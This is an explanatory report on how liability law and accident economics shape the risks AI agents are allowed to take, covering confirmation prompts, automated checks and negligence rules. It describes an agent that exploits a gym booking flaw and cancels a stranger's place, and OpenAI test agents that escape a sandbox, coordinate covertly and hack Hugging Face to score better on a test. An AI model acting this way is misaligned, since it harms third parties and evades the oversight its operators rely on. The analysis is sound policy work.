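# How liability law shapes the risks that developers let AI agents take

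## What is an AI agent's risk appetite, and who could be made to pay for harm?

Liability law sets out when a person or company must pay for harm to someone else. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as making bookings and purchases, sending messages, or writing and running code, with little or no human approval of each step. When an agent harms somebody, a court may have to decide who pays, and the prospect of paying may change how companies build future agents.

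An AI agent's developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. Developers make dozens of design choices that determine the agent's risk appetite, which is how much chance of harm it will accept to complete its task. In 2026, Solicitors Journal, a magazine for British lawyers, found no court decision that directly addressed liability for harm caused by AI agents, so lawyers reason from older rules for careless people, faulty goods, employers and dangerous activities.

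### Acting for someone

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent is usually built around a large language model (LLM), the same kind of program that powers a chatbot. It also has external tools, data sources, memory and planning software, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together.

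A chatbot's wrong answer does harm mostly when somebody relies on it, and a traveller who gets bad visa advice can still check it before flying. An agent can file the wrong visa application itself, before the traveller has a chance to catch the mistake.

Delegation also leaves gaps because, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, it is impractical to write down every situation an agent might meet. In one of their examples, a shopper gives an agent a purchase list and a budget, but these don't specify whether the agent may open a second account to collect a new-customer discount. Whether it does so depends largely on how the developer trained and configured it.

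Most agent actions are harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by software built on its models and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. Claude classified the calls with limited information about what happened after them.

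### The gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported one such action, which Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also recounts. An Australian man, known publicly only as Andrew, asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent allegedly found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit.

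Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person in first place. It described this to Andrew as a test that "actually went through" and said he was now third. He asked it to reverse the cancellation. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* adds that the system returned an error and the stranger's place was gone.

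The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. That is fair, but asking for the top place on a waiting list already implies some disadvantage to the people ahead.

Four roles matter for liability:

- The **user** gives the agent its task. Here that is Andrew.
- The **developer** trains the model or builds the agent. Two candidates share this role: Anthropic, which trained Claude, and the makers of OpenClaw, who built the software around it.
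- The **deployer** is a business that puts an agent to work in its own service or operations. Nobody clearly fills this role, because Andrew ran the agent himself. Had the gym offered its members a booking agent, the gym would have been the deployer.
- The **third party** is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer, deployer or user. That is the stranger on the waiting list.

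The gym doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It suffered an intrusion, but its booking system also lacked a basic check, so The Next Web lists it among those who might be to blame. For other cases, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud company that hosts a model to the list, and notes that courts can divide responsibility among several parties.

### The settings that make up risk appetite

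No single dial controls how much risk an agent takes. The table shows the main settings, with a booking agent as the example.

| Setting | Cautious end | Bold end |
|---|---|---|
| Access to accounts and tools | The agent can change only the user's own bookings | The agent can send any request the site will accept |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | The user approves each cancellation or payment | The agent acts first and reports afterwards |
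| Refusal threshold | The agent stops when harm is merely possible | The agent stops only when harm is nearly certain |
| Spending limit | A fixed sum for each task | Whatever the linked card allows |
| Isolation during tests | Test machines have no route to the internet | Tests run on live websites |
| Monitoring and logs | Staff can see every action and halt the agent | Staff read sparse logs after a complaint |
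| Date of release | After adversarial testing and a small trial | As soon as the agent completes its tasks |

The five-country guidance leans towards the left-hand column. It recommends only the permissions a task needs, human approval at important steps, detailed logs, and a gradual roll-out in which the agent gains freedom as operators learn its limits. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should by default stop and pass the matter to a person.

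Different settings guard against different harms. Narrower access, or a confirmation step before any cancellation, would probably have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list, but a spending limit would not have. Some settings also fail in use. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that had no internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then slowed its research, including work on its newest model, to put safeguards in place.

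Developers set an agent's default level of autonomy, but users can change it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which means many of them had switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. To determine who chose the risk in a given session, a court would have to look at both the default and any changes the user made.

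### What tightening costs

Asking a person to confirm an agent's steps lets them stop a harmful one, but only if they are paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the command in one prompt with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

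The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer would. Anthropic also published the result while making the automated check its default. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with reviewers getting tired. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that confirmation is better used for a few important questions, which users seem to consider more carefully than a stream of small ones.

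Prompts also reduce how much work gets done. Business customers who used the automated check completed about 25% more code submissions than those who did not. Customers chose whether to adopt it, so part of the difference may come from the kind of team that adopts new tools early.

The refusal threshold involves a more direct tradeoff between blocking legitimate actions and letting unwanted ones through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares a strict first-stage check with a full version that checks again before blocking. The strict check blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions, and the full version blocked only 0.4%. But the full version also let through 17% of "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the strict check.

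Suppose that one action in a thousand is overeager. Over 10,000 actions, the looser setting then spares users about 800 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. That trade is worthwhile if the extra action overwrites a scratch file, but probably not if it wipes a customer database. The miss rates are based on only 52 real examples, so the true ratio could be quite different.

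A wrongful block doesn't have to ruin the task, either, because the agent can often find a narrower or safer way to do the same thing. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

### The legal vocabulary

An AI agent cannot pay damages, the money that a court orders one party to pay another to make up for harm. It is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make a contract in its own right or be a defendant. Any claim therefore has to be brought against a human being or a company.

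Most claims for damages fall under contract law or tort law. Contract law enforces promises that the parties made to each other, and those parties can agree in advance who bears which loss. A developer's terms of service may therefore settle much between the developer and the user, but they do little for a third party who never agreed to them. Tort law covers wrongs outside any agreement, and it is the main way for a third party to seek damages from the people behind the agent.

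Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, breaks a typical tort claim into three steps: identify a harm, connect it to a particular party, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Agents make each step harder. Several companies may have contributed to the system, and its behaviour is difficult to predict or to explain afterwards. A claim can fail at the first step, since tort law usually requires material damage and a court may award nothing for a lost place on a waiting list. Hardly anyone would sue over the booking case, though it is useful for comparing rules.

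Four rules could apply to harm from an agent:

- **Negligence**: a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused foreseeable harm.
- **Strict product liability**: a maker or seller pays for harm that a defect in its product causes, and the victim need not prove carelessness.
- **Agency law**: the person or company for whom someone acts, called the principal, can owe damages for that other's wrong, as an employer answers for an employee (vicarious liability).
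- **Strict liability**, or liability without fault: a party pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was.

Courts would find some of these easier to use than others. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so victims would have to prove negligence. European Union countries must put new rules that treat software as a product into national law by 9 December 2026. Solicitors Journal explains that the employee comparison is difficult to apply in English law because an agent is not a legal person whose wrongs an employer could be liable for.

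### Three ways a developer might respond

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to change its agent's settings, but the change may not help.

Over-caution means taking precautions whose burden, in money or lost usefulness, is greater than the harm they prevent. For example, a booking agent that refused to use any website that holds other customers' data would never remove a stranger from a list, but it would also be unable to book a class.

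Defensive design lowers the maker's chance of losing a lawsuit without lowering harm. Approval prompts can work this way. If users click "yes" 97% of the time and miss most dangerous commands, a prompt may protect nobody, but it still records the user's consent. A maker could also add the same prompt in an honest attempt at safety, so we can't infer the motive from the design alone.

A genuine safety improvement reduces expected harm by more than it costs. A rule that stops an agent from cancelling reservations its user does not own would very likely qualify, because it costs almost nothing and few users have a legitimate need to cancel someone else's reservation.

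Any of these changes can reduce a developer's legal bills, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in lawsuits which one occurred. They would need the rate of harm per task before and after the change, sorted by severity, along with any increase in refused tasks, delay and abandoned work. They would also need a comparison group of similar agents whose developers faced no new liability, because models improve quickly for other reasons. Finally, they would have to track the users who leave, because a strict default can push people towards having no safeguard at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

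Anthropic has published some of the harm data. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The severity scale's examples also all involve damage to the user's own files or company, such as deleted database rows or leaked source code. Harm to outsiders, where tort law matters most, would need a separate count.

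## How should the threat of damages change what a developer builds?

Economists usually treat accidents as a problem of cost. Precautions cost money and so do accidents, and the best level of precaution is the one that makes the two costs together as small as possible. Let x be what a developer spends on precaution, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm. The aim is then to minimise

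x + p(x)H

The chance of harm falls as x rises, but each extra dollar of precaution reduces it by less than the one before. Beyond some point, another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, and spending it is over-caution.

The developer always pays x. The legal rule determines whether it also pays H, so the law can change what the developer builds.

### Three versions of one agent

A hypothetical agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year. Each harm it causes costs a third party $20,000, and its developer can choose among three designs.

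| What the user must confirm | Cost of confirming | Harms a year | Loss to third parties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 100 | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Irreversible steps | $0.5m | 30 | $0.6m | $1.1m |
| Almost everything | $0.7m | 25 | $0.5m | $1.2m |

The middle design is the best of the three. Confirming almost everything prevents five more harms, worth $100,000, but it costs another $200,000.

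The Hand formula, a well-known test of negligence, rests on the same comparison. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B < PL. Confirming irreversible steps costs $0.5m and prevents $1.4m of harm, so a developer who omitted it would be negligent under this test. The test doesn't require the developer to go further and confirm almost everything, because the extra confirmations don't prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

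The formula has to be applied to one extra precaution at a time. Someone who compared the strictest design directly with one that has no confirmations would find that it prevents $1.5m of harm at a cost of $0.7m, and would wrongly conclude that the law should demand it.

The next table shows what the developer would pay under three rules. The negligence row assumes that everyone knows the standard is to confirm irreversible steps, and that a careless developer pays for all the harm its agent causes.

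| Rule | Confirm nothing | Confirm irreversible steps | Confirm almost everything | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0.5m | $0.7m | Nothing |
| Strict liability | $2.0m | $1.1m | $1.2m | Irreversible steps |
| Clear negligence standard | $2.0m | $0.5m | $0.7m | Irreversible steps |

Without liability, the developer saves money by leaving confirmations out. Strict liability makes its costs the same as society's, so it picks the design that is best overall. Under a negligence rule, it spends $0.5m to avoid a bill of $2.0m, and then has no reason to spend more.

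Both rules therefore lead to the same design. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown. Under strict liability the developer pays $0.6m for the 30 harms that remain, while under negligence the victims bear that loss.

Under strict liability, a court only needs to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the developer did. Some precautions are practically impossible to observe from outside. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and a developer's equivalent might be how long its staff spend investigating an odd test result. A negligence standard can't include a precaution that the court can't observe, so only strict liability gives developers an incentive to take it.

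All of this assumes that damages equal the harm, that every victim claims, that lawsuits cost nothing and that the developer can pay. It also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average cost, not about the chance of an unusually bad year.

### How many tasks the agent does

The harm an agent causes depends on how much it does as well as how carefully it works. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the two rules affect the amount of activity differently, even when they produce the same level of care.

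His example is a taxi business whose drivers sometimes hit pedestrians despite driving carefully. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents. Rides are too cheap, so people take too many and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected damages and people take fewer rides.

Let z be the number of tasks and b(z) their total benefit, and let x and p(x) now be the precaution cost and chance of harm for each task. The social goal is to maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)H). Strict liability gives the developer the same goal. Under negligence, a careful developer maximises b(z) − zx, which leaves out the remaining expected harm, zp(x)H.

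With the middle design, confirmations cost 50 cents a task and the remaining harm averages 60 cents. Suppose a task is worth 80 cents to a user, after the ordinary cost of running the agent. Under negligence, competition brings the charge for precautions down to 50 cents, so the user runs the task even though it costs society $1.10. Under strict liability, the charge is $1.10, so the user doesn't run it. The difference between the rules grows with the harm that remains after careful design, so it matters little for an agent whose remaining harm is a fraction of a cent.

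Victims can also take precautions. The gym in the booking case could have checked who was cancelling a reservation, and a rule that always compensated it in full would weaken its incentive to check. Courts can address this by reducing or refusing damages to careless victims. They still can't lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the full loss, and damages only move the loss from one to the other. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can solve this problem.

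The case for liability is strongest for harm to third parties, because customers can sometimes protect themselves by choosing safer products. If diners knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, careless restaurants would lose business and liability would add little. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that becomes safer cannot charge more for it, so liability is still needed. Users of an agent may learn which products delete their files, but they have much less reason to find out which ones harm strangers, and the strangers are not customers who can take their business elsewhere.

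### When the developer cannot predict the court

The clear negligence standard in the example is unrealistic. "Reasonable care" is vague, and a developer has to choose a design before any judge or jury has applied that standard to agents.

Suppose courts always find the agent without confirmations careless, find the middle design careless 60% of the time, and find the strictest design careless 10% of the time. A careless developer still pays for all the harm. Its expected costs become:

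- **Confirm nothing:** $2.0m
- **Confirm irreversible steps:** $0.5m + 60% of $0.6m = $0.86m
- **Confirm almost everything:** $0.7m + 10% of $0.5m = $0.75m

The developer now picks the strictest design, although it costs society $100,000 a year more than the middle one. It spends an extra $200,000 on confirmations mainly to improve its odds in court. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) emphasised this kind of over-compliance. It can happen even when courts are not extremely erratic. If the developer's risk of losing in court with the strictest design stays at 10%, it switches to that design once its risk with the middle one passes about 42%.

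Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Calfee and Craswell's 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, distinguishes two effects. A developer that may escape liability gains less from reducing harm, which encourages too little care. But extra care also lowers the chance of having to pay at all, and this encourages too much. If courts found the agent without confirmations careless only 20% of the time, and never faulted the other two designs, confirming nothing would cost the developer $0.4m. It would choose that over the middle design, which costs $0.5m.

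Over-compliance also depends on how courts calculate damages. In the example, a developer that falls slightly short of the standard pays for every harm, including those that a careful design would also have caused. Calfee and Craswell show that if the developer pays only for the harm a careful design would have prevented, uncertainty leads to too little care and never to too much. Under that rule, a court that faulted the middle design for not confirming almost everything would award damages for five harms, or $0.1m, instead of thirty. The expected cost of the middle design would be $0.56m, and the developer would have no reason to require more confirmations. In practice, courts often cannot tell which accidents a better design would have prevented, and they then sometimes award damages for all of them.

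Courts could also correct the developer's incentives by changing the size of damages. If they awarded half the harm in the 60%/10% example, the three designs would cost the developer $1.0m, $0.68m and $0.725m, and it would choose the middle one again. Lower damages would improve the outcome here because, under full damages, the developer gains too much from looking careful.

Some direct evidence suggests that findings of fault for AI are hard to predict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 199 Americans two invented cases each and asked them to divide the fault as jurors would. About 36% of participants put some of it on the AI system itself. When told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked to divide the fault again, participants often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim. This happened in 27% to 73% of the relevant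 answers, depending on the measure used.

Small shifts of this kind can decide a case. Under contributory negligence, which bars any victim who is even slightly at fault from recovering damages, a person with a $100,000 injury and 1% of the blame gets nothing. Under the more common rule, which reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, the same person gets $99,000. Real juries may shift blame less, because the participants answered online without deliberating and the researchers wrote cases close to such legal thresholds. Still, shifting blame to victims lowers the damages a company can expect to pay, which suggests it will take too little care.

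### When most harms never lead to a claim

If only one harm in ten leads to a claim under strict liability, the agent without confirmations costs its developer $0.2m in damages. The middle design costs $0.56m and the strictest $0.75m. The developer therefore takes no precautions, and third parties suffer 100 harms a year.

The middle design would be the cheapest only if victims claimed for more than about 36% of harms. A clear negligence standard would lower that threshold to 25%, because a developer that meets the standard does not pay for the harms that remain. If victims claimed for only 10% of harms, the middle design would not be the cheapest under either rule.

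Claims against agents will probably be rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about their risk management. A victim may not know that an agent was involved. Many losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit, like the lost place in the gym class.

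Shavell's survey has an example of how wasteful it can be when victims don't sue. Without precautions, an accident is certain to happen and does $100 of harm. A $1 precaution would cut its probability to 1%. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues, the injurer takes no precaution and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the precaution would be worth taking, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be only $4. But victims decide whether to sue after the accident, when deterrence can no longer help them.

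There can also be too many lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive, and a suit that changes nobody's behaviour adds to that expense without preventing any harm.

When some harms never lead to a claim, the textbook remedy is to multiply damages by one over the probability of paying. If the developer pays for one harm in ten, each successful claimant would receive ten times the harm, and a strictly liable developer would again choose the middle design. Under a negligence rule with the unpredictable courts described above, multiplying by ten would be too much and the developer would return to the strictest design, while multiplying by five would lead it to choose the middle one. To set the right multiplier, a legislature would have to know both the claim rate and how uncertain the standard is,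 and for AI agents nobody has good figures for either.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

So far the developer has borne the full cost of confirmations, but some of it may fall on other people, such as a supplier waiting for an order that the user has yet to approve. Suppose such delays account for $0.10m of the middle design's cost and $0.25m of the strictest design's, and that the developer loses no revenue from them.

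Under strict liability with perfect courts, the middle design now costs the developer $0.40m in confirmations and $0.60m in damages, or $1.00m in total. The strictest design costs it $0.45m and $0.50m, or $0.95m, so the developer picks that one, although the totals for society have not changed. It gives up too much usefulness for safety because it pays for all the harm its agent does but isn't paid for all the good. A clear negligence standard avoids the problem in this case, because the middle design costs the developer only the $0.40m in confirmations and a stricter design brings it no legal benefit.

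The same imbalance affects how much an agent gets used. Suppose the task worth 80 cents to its user also brings someone else 40 cents of benefit. It is then worth $1.20 in total and costs society $1.10, so it should go ahead. The user won't run it at the strict-liability charge of $1.10 but will at the negligence charge of 50 cents. Which rule leads to the better amount of use therefore depends on whether unpaid harms or unpaid benefits are larger, and this probably varies a lot between a coding agent and one that sends unsolicited sales messages.

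Liability also affects which products a company develops next. In a simple model by Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a firm's research effort on a new technology equals

extra profit from the new technology + (risk of the old − risk of the new) × expected legal cost of an injury

Higher legal costs increase a developer's effort to build a new product if it is safer than the old one, and reduce that effort if it is riskier. A company that sells only a chatbot might therefore hesitate to release its first agent, while a company that already sells a risky agent would work harder on a safer replacement. Legal costs matter most when the extra profit from the new product is modest. Developers will still build a sufficiently profitable agent unless it is extremely dangerous.

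### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Several companies handle most agents, and more than one of them can reduce the harm an agent causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a point from accident economics to these companies: a party that could prevent harm but never pays for it will invest too little in prevention. For example, a person who approves an agent's last step may face liability while the designer of the memory system that caused the error does not.

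Contracts with customers can give a model provider some reason to invest in safety even if it isn't liable for accidents, but that may not be enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model, but the provider has to bargain over the fee and captures only part of the gain. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $600,000 and save ten firms $100,000 each. If bargaining would give the provider half of the savings, it would receive only $500,000 and so wouldn't make the improvement, even though the firms would save $1m in total.

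In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise total safety investment, but they also reduce profits and may slow adoption. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that AI gives them only a small cost advantage. The model leaves out catastrophic harm, and its main measure of welfare does not count accidents' harm to consumers. It is therefore a better guide to companies' incentives than to the right level of safety.

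De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare holding the developer liable with holding the deployer liable. In their model, a deployer, such as a medical practice, must decide whether to do something risky, and an AI system recommends for or against it. The deployer can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some of the unreliable ones. If things go wrong, a third party is harmed, and the deployer's reputation suffers regardless of who pays damages.

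If the deployer is liable, it checks the AI's recommendations whenever checking is worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, going ahead is worth 4, harm to the third party is 20 and the loss of reputation is 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable recommendations. The paper's formulas then imply that a liable deployer checks favourable recommendations when the AI's chance of being reliable is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range it doesn't go ahead, and above it the deployer follows favourable recommendations without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the deployer never checks and follows every favourable recommendation, because the developer will pay for the harm.

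De Chiara and colleagues also conclude that developer liability can sometimes lead to too little risk-taking. The more convincing mechanism in their paper is that a liable developer that expects careless deployers can set its price so high that nobody buys, which prevents even careful, worthwhile uses. They instead explain the result by arguing that a deployer with a valuable reputation avoids the AI because it foresees that it will not bother to check. This explanation is doubtful because, at a given price and accuracy, moving damages to the developer makes every way of using the AI cheaper for the deployer without changing the safe option, so it should not deter a deployer that would otherwise have used the system.

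Developer liability encourages investment in accuracy, which may outweigh these distortions. The model assumes that deployers cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so they won't pay extra for it. Only the threat of damages then leads a developer to make its system more accurate than the general state of the technology would. The better rule depends on how accurate AI already is. Deployer liability can be better while human checking is essential, but once systems are accurate enough that checking adds little, developer liability is better because it still encourages developers to improve them.

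This trade-off disappears if deployers can observe accuracy. They would then pay more for a better system, and deployer liability alone would produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Credible independent testing would therefore strengthen the case for putting liability on deployers.

The paper also examines a compromise in which the deployer is liable unless it checked the AI's output. If it did check, the developer pays. This leads to too much checking. If a court can verify that the deployer checked but not what it found, a deployer with little reputation at stake may check only to shift liability to the developer, then go ahead even if it finds a problem. An approval prompt that exists mainly to record the user's consent would be a similar kind of defensive design.

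### Harm that remains when everyone was careful

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes another rule, "manufacturer residual liability", for robots with a human operator. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show that the robot had a defect.

Operators and victims then take care to avoid the loss. The manufacturer knows it will pay for whatever accidents remain, so it keeps investing in research until another dollar of research would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A court doesn't have to decide how much research would have been reasonable, a question it would be poorly equipped to answer.

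The rule's weakness is that it allows overuse, since a careful operator never pays for the remaining accidents and so has no reason to run the robot less. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could measure usage and charge for the risk. This would be relatively easy for AI agents, since developers can meter their usage. In the confirmation example, the developer would add 60 cents to the price of each task, and the user who values a task at 80 cents would again do without it. Under a flat subscription, an extra task would cost the user nothing, so the overuse would return.

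The result also requires competitive markets and courts that can recognise a careless operator. For an AI agent, a court would have to decide whether the operator was careless to switch off permission checks, or to approve the fiftieth request in an afternoon. The proposal also assumes that the operator has some real control. A fully autonomous robot has no operator, so the rule becomes ordinary strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

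## When is a developer negligent for what its agent did?

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

The Trump administration favours existing liability law over new safety rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the supporters of this approach. But she notes that few precedents establish how careful an AI company has to be, or who pays when both the developer and the user shaped what the agent did.

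Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it. They also have to show that the breach caused foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates.

### The booking case, element by element

A duty of care is a legal obligation to be careful towards certain people. Companies generally owe one to anyone they might foreseeably injure, so a developer whose agent drives a forklift owes a duty to the people in the warehouse. The stranger on the gym's waiting list suffered no injury or property damage, so a court would probably find that neither Anthropic nor the makers of OpenClaw owed the stranger a duty, and the negligence claim would fail.

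If a court did recognise a duty, the stranger would try to prove a breach by naming a precaution that the developer left out and arguing that a reasonable company would have taken it. A ban on cancelling other people's reservations would be easy to add, but a general-purpose agent visits millions of websites and no developer can write rules for each one. A more realistic precaution is to instruct the agent to stop and tell the user whenever it finds that a website lacks a security check. Anthropic could argue that this instruction belonged in OpenClaw's software, and OpenClaw's makers could argue that it belonged in the model.

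Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so the developer need not have predicted the specific flaw in the booking system. A developer can foresee that an agent told to reach the top of a waiting list may push someone else down it. Behaviour that no agent has shown before is harder to foresee, but each published incident makes similar incidents easier to foresee.

To prove causation, the stranger must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. This would be difficult if the precaution was a confirmation prompt, because Andrew would probably have approved it. He had asked to move to the top of the list, and users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt they see. The claim would be stronger if the developer had failed to limit the agent's access, because the agent could not have gotten past such a limit. The gym's missing check and Andrew's request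 also contributed to the harm, so a court might make the developer pay only part of the damages.

In most civil cases, "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. If a precaution would have cut the number of harms from p to q, the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is

(p − q) / p

In the earlier example with three designs, confirming irreversible steps reduced harms from 100 a year to 30. There is therefore a 70% chance that these confirmations would have prevented any given victim's harm, so all 100 victims of the design without them could prove causation. Confirming almost everything would reduce harms only from 30 to 25. The chance that the extra confirmations would have prevented a given harm is then 17%, so none of those 30 victims could prove causation, even if a court thought the developer careless for leaving them out. A court that applied this test strictly would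 remove much of the pressure towards over-caution that uncertain standards create.

Courts rarely have figures on how much a precaution would have reduced the risk of harm. A developer could produce them by running the same task hundreds of times with and without the precaution. A victim usually can't, because the developer controls the model, its settings and the logs.

### How a court decides what was reasonable

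Judges and juries often start with what other companies in the industry do. Custom is useful evidence because it shows which precautions are practical, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932, Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, ruled on a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few other tugs carried radios either. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

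Developers of AI agents have had little time to form customs, and a few companies will set most of them. If every large developer let its agents act without confirmation, that would be weak evidence that the practice was reasonable, because each developer might be saving money at the expense of strangers.

Published safety standards work in a similar way. A claimant could cite the five-country guidance on agents to argue that a developer fell short, and a developer that had followed it could cite it in its defence. The court would not have to accept either argument.

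In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as a breach of duty in itself, or creates a presumption of one, if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from the type of harm that occurred. Obeying the statute usually doesn't prove that a company took enough care.

California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and to report incidents. A developer that ignored its own framework would give claimants good evidence of carelessness, even if a court decided that breaking the statute didn't by itself prove negligence. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to limit what they commit to in them.

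### When the loss is only money

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. If an agent steers a delivery robot through a shop window because someone was careless, the shopkeeper can usually recover the cost of the glass and the sales lost during repairs. If the agent instead takes a payment network offline for a day, the shopkeeper usually can't recover the lost sales from whoever was careless.

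Courts limit these claims because financial losses spread. The payment failure might cause thousands of shops to lose a day's sales, their suppliers to lose orders, and the suppliers' employees to lose wages. Damages could far exceed what the careless party might have expected. Another reason is that businesses can often protect themselves through contracts and insurance, though this argument is weak against someone who did not know an agent was involved. Courts make exceptions, such as when a professional gives advice knowing that a particular person will rely on it.

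Agents mostly handle accounts, bookings, purchases and data, so this limit matters more for them than for cars or machinery. If every harm in the three-design example were purely financial, a developer that owed no duty would face no liability and would leave confirmations out.

Ramakrishnan illustrates what he calls a "remedial black-hole problem" with a sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. A human salesperson would be liable for fraud, but the agent is not a legal person and the developer did not intend to deceive anybody, so neither is liable for fraud. Existing negligence law also gives the developer no duty to prevent the loss, so the consumer recovers nothing.

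English law has a similar gap for purely financial losses. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that studies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm from AI. It starts from ordinary legal principles, so any liability falls on the people and companies that build or use an AI system. The statement doesn't bind courts, but judges have relied on the group's earlier work on cryptoassets. To recover a purely financial loss in negligence, an English claimant generally has to show that the defendant took on responsibility towards them. A developer that has never dealt with the claimant will rarely have done so.

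### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that the company had reduced the models' cyber-security guardrails for the test and had left the test environment only one link to the open internet, through another company's software.

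The models got out through that link on 9 July. Two days later they entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they took about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

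According to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's agents were looking for data that would help them score better on the test. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face.

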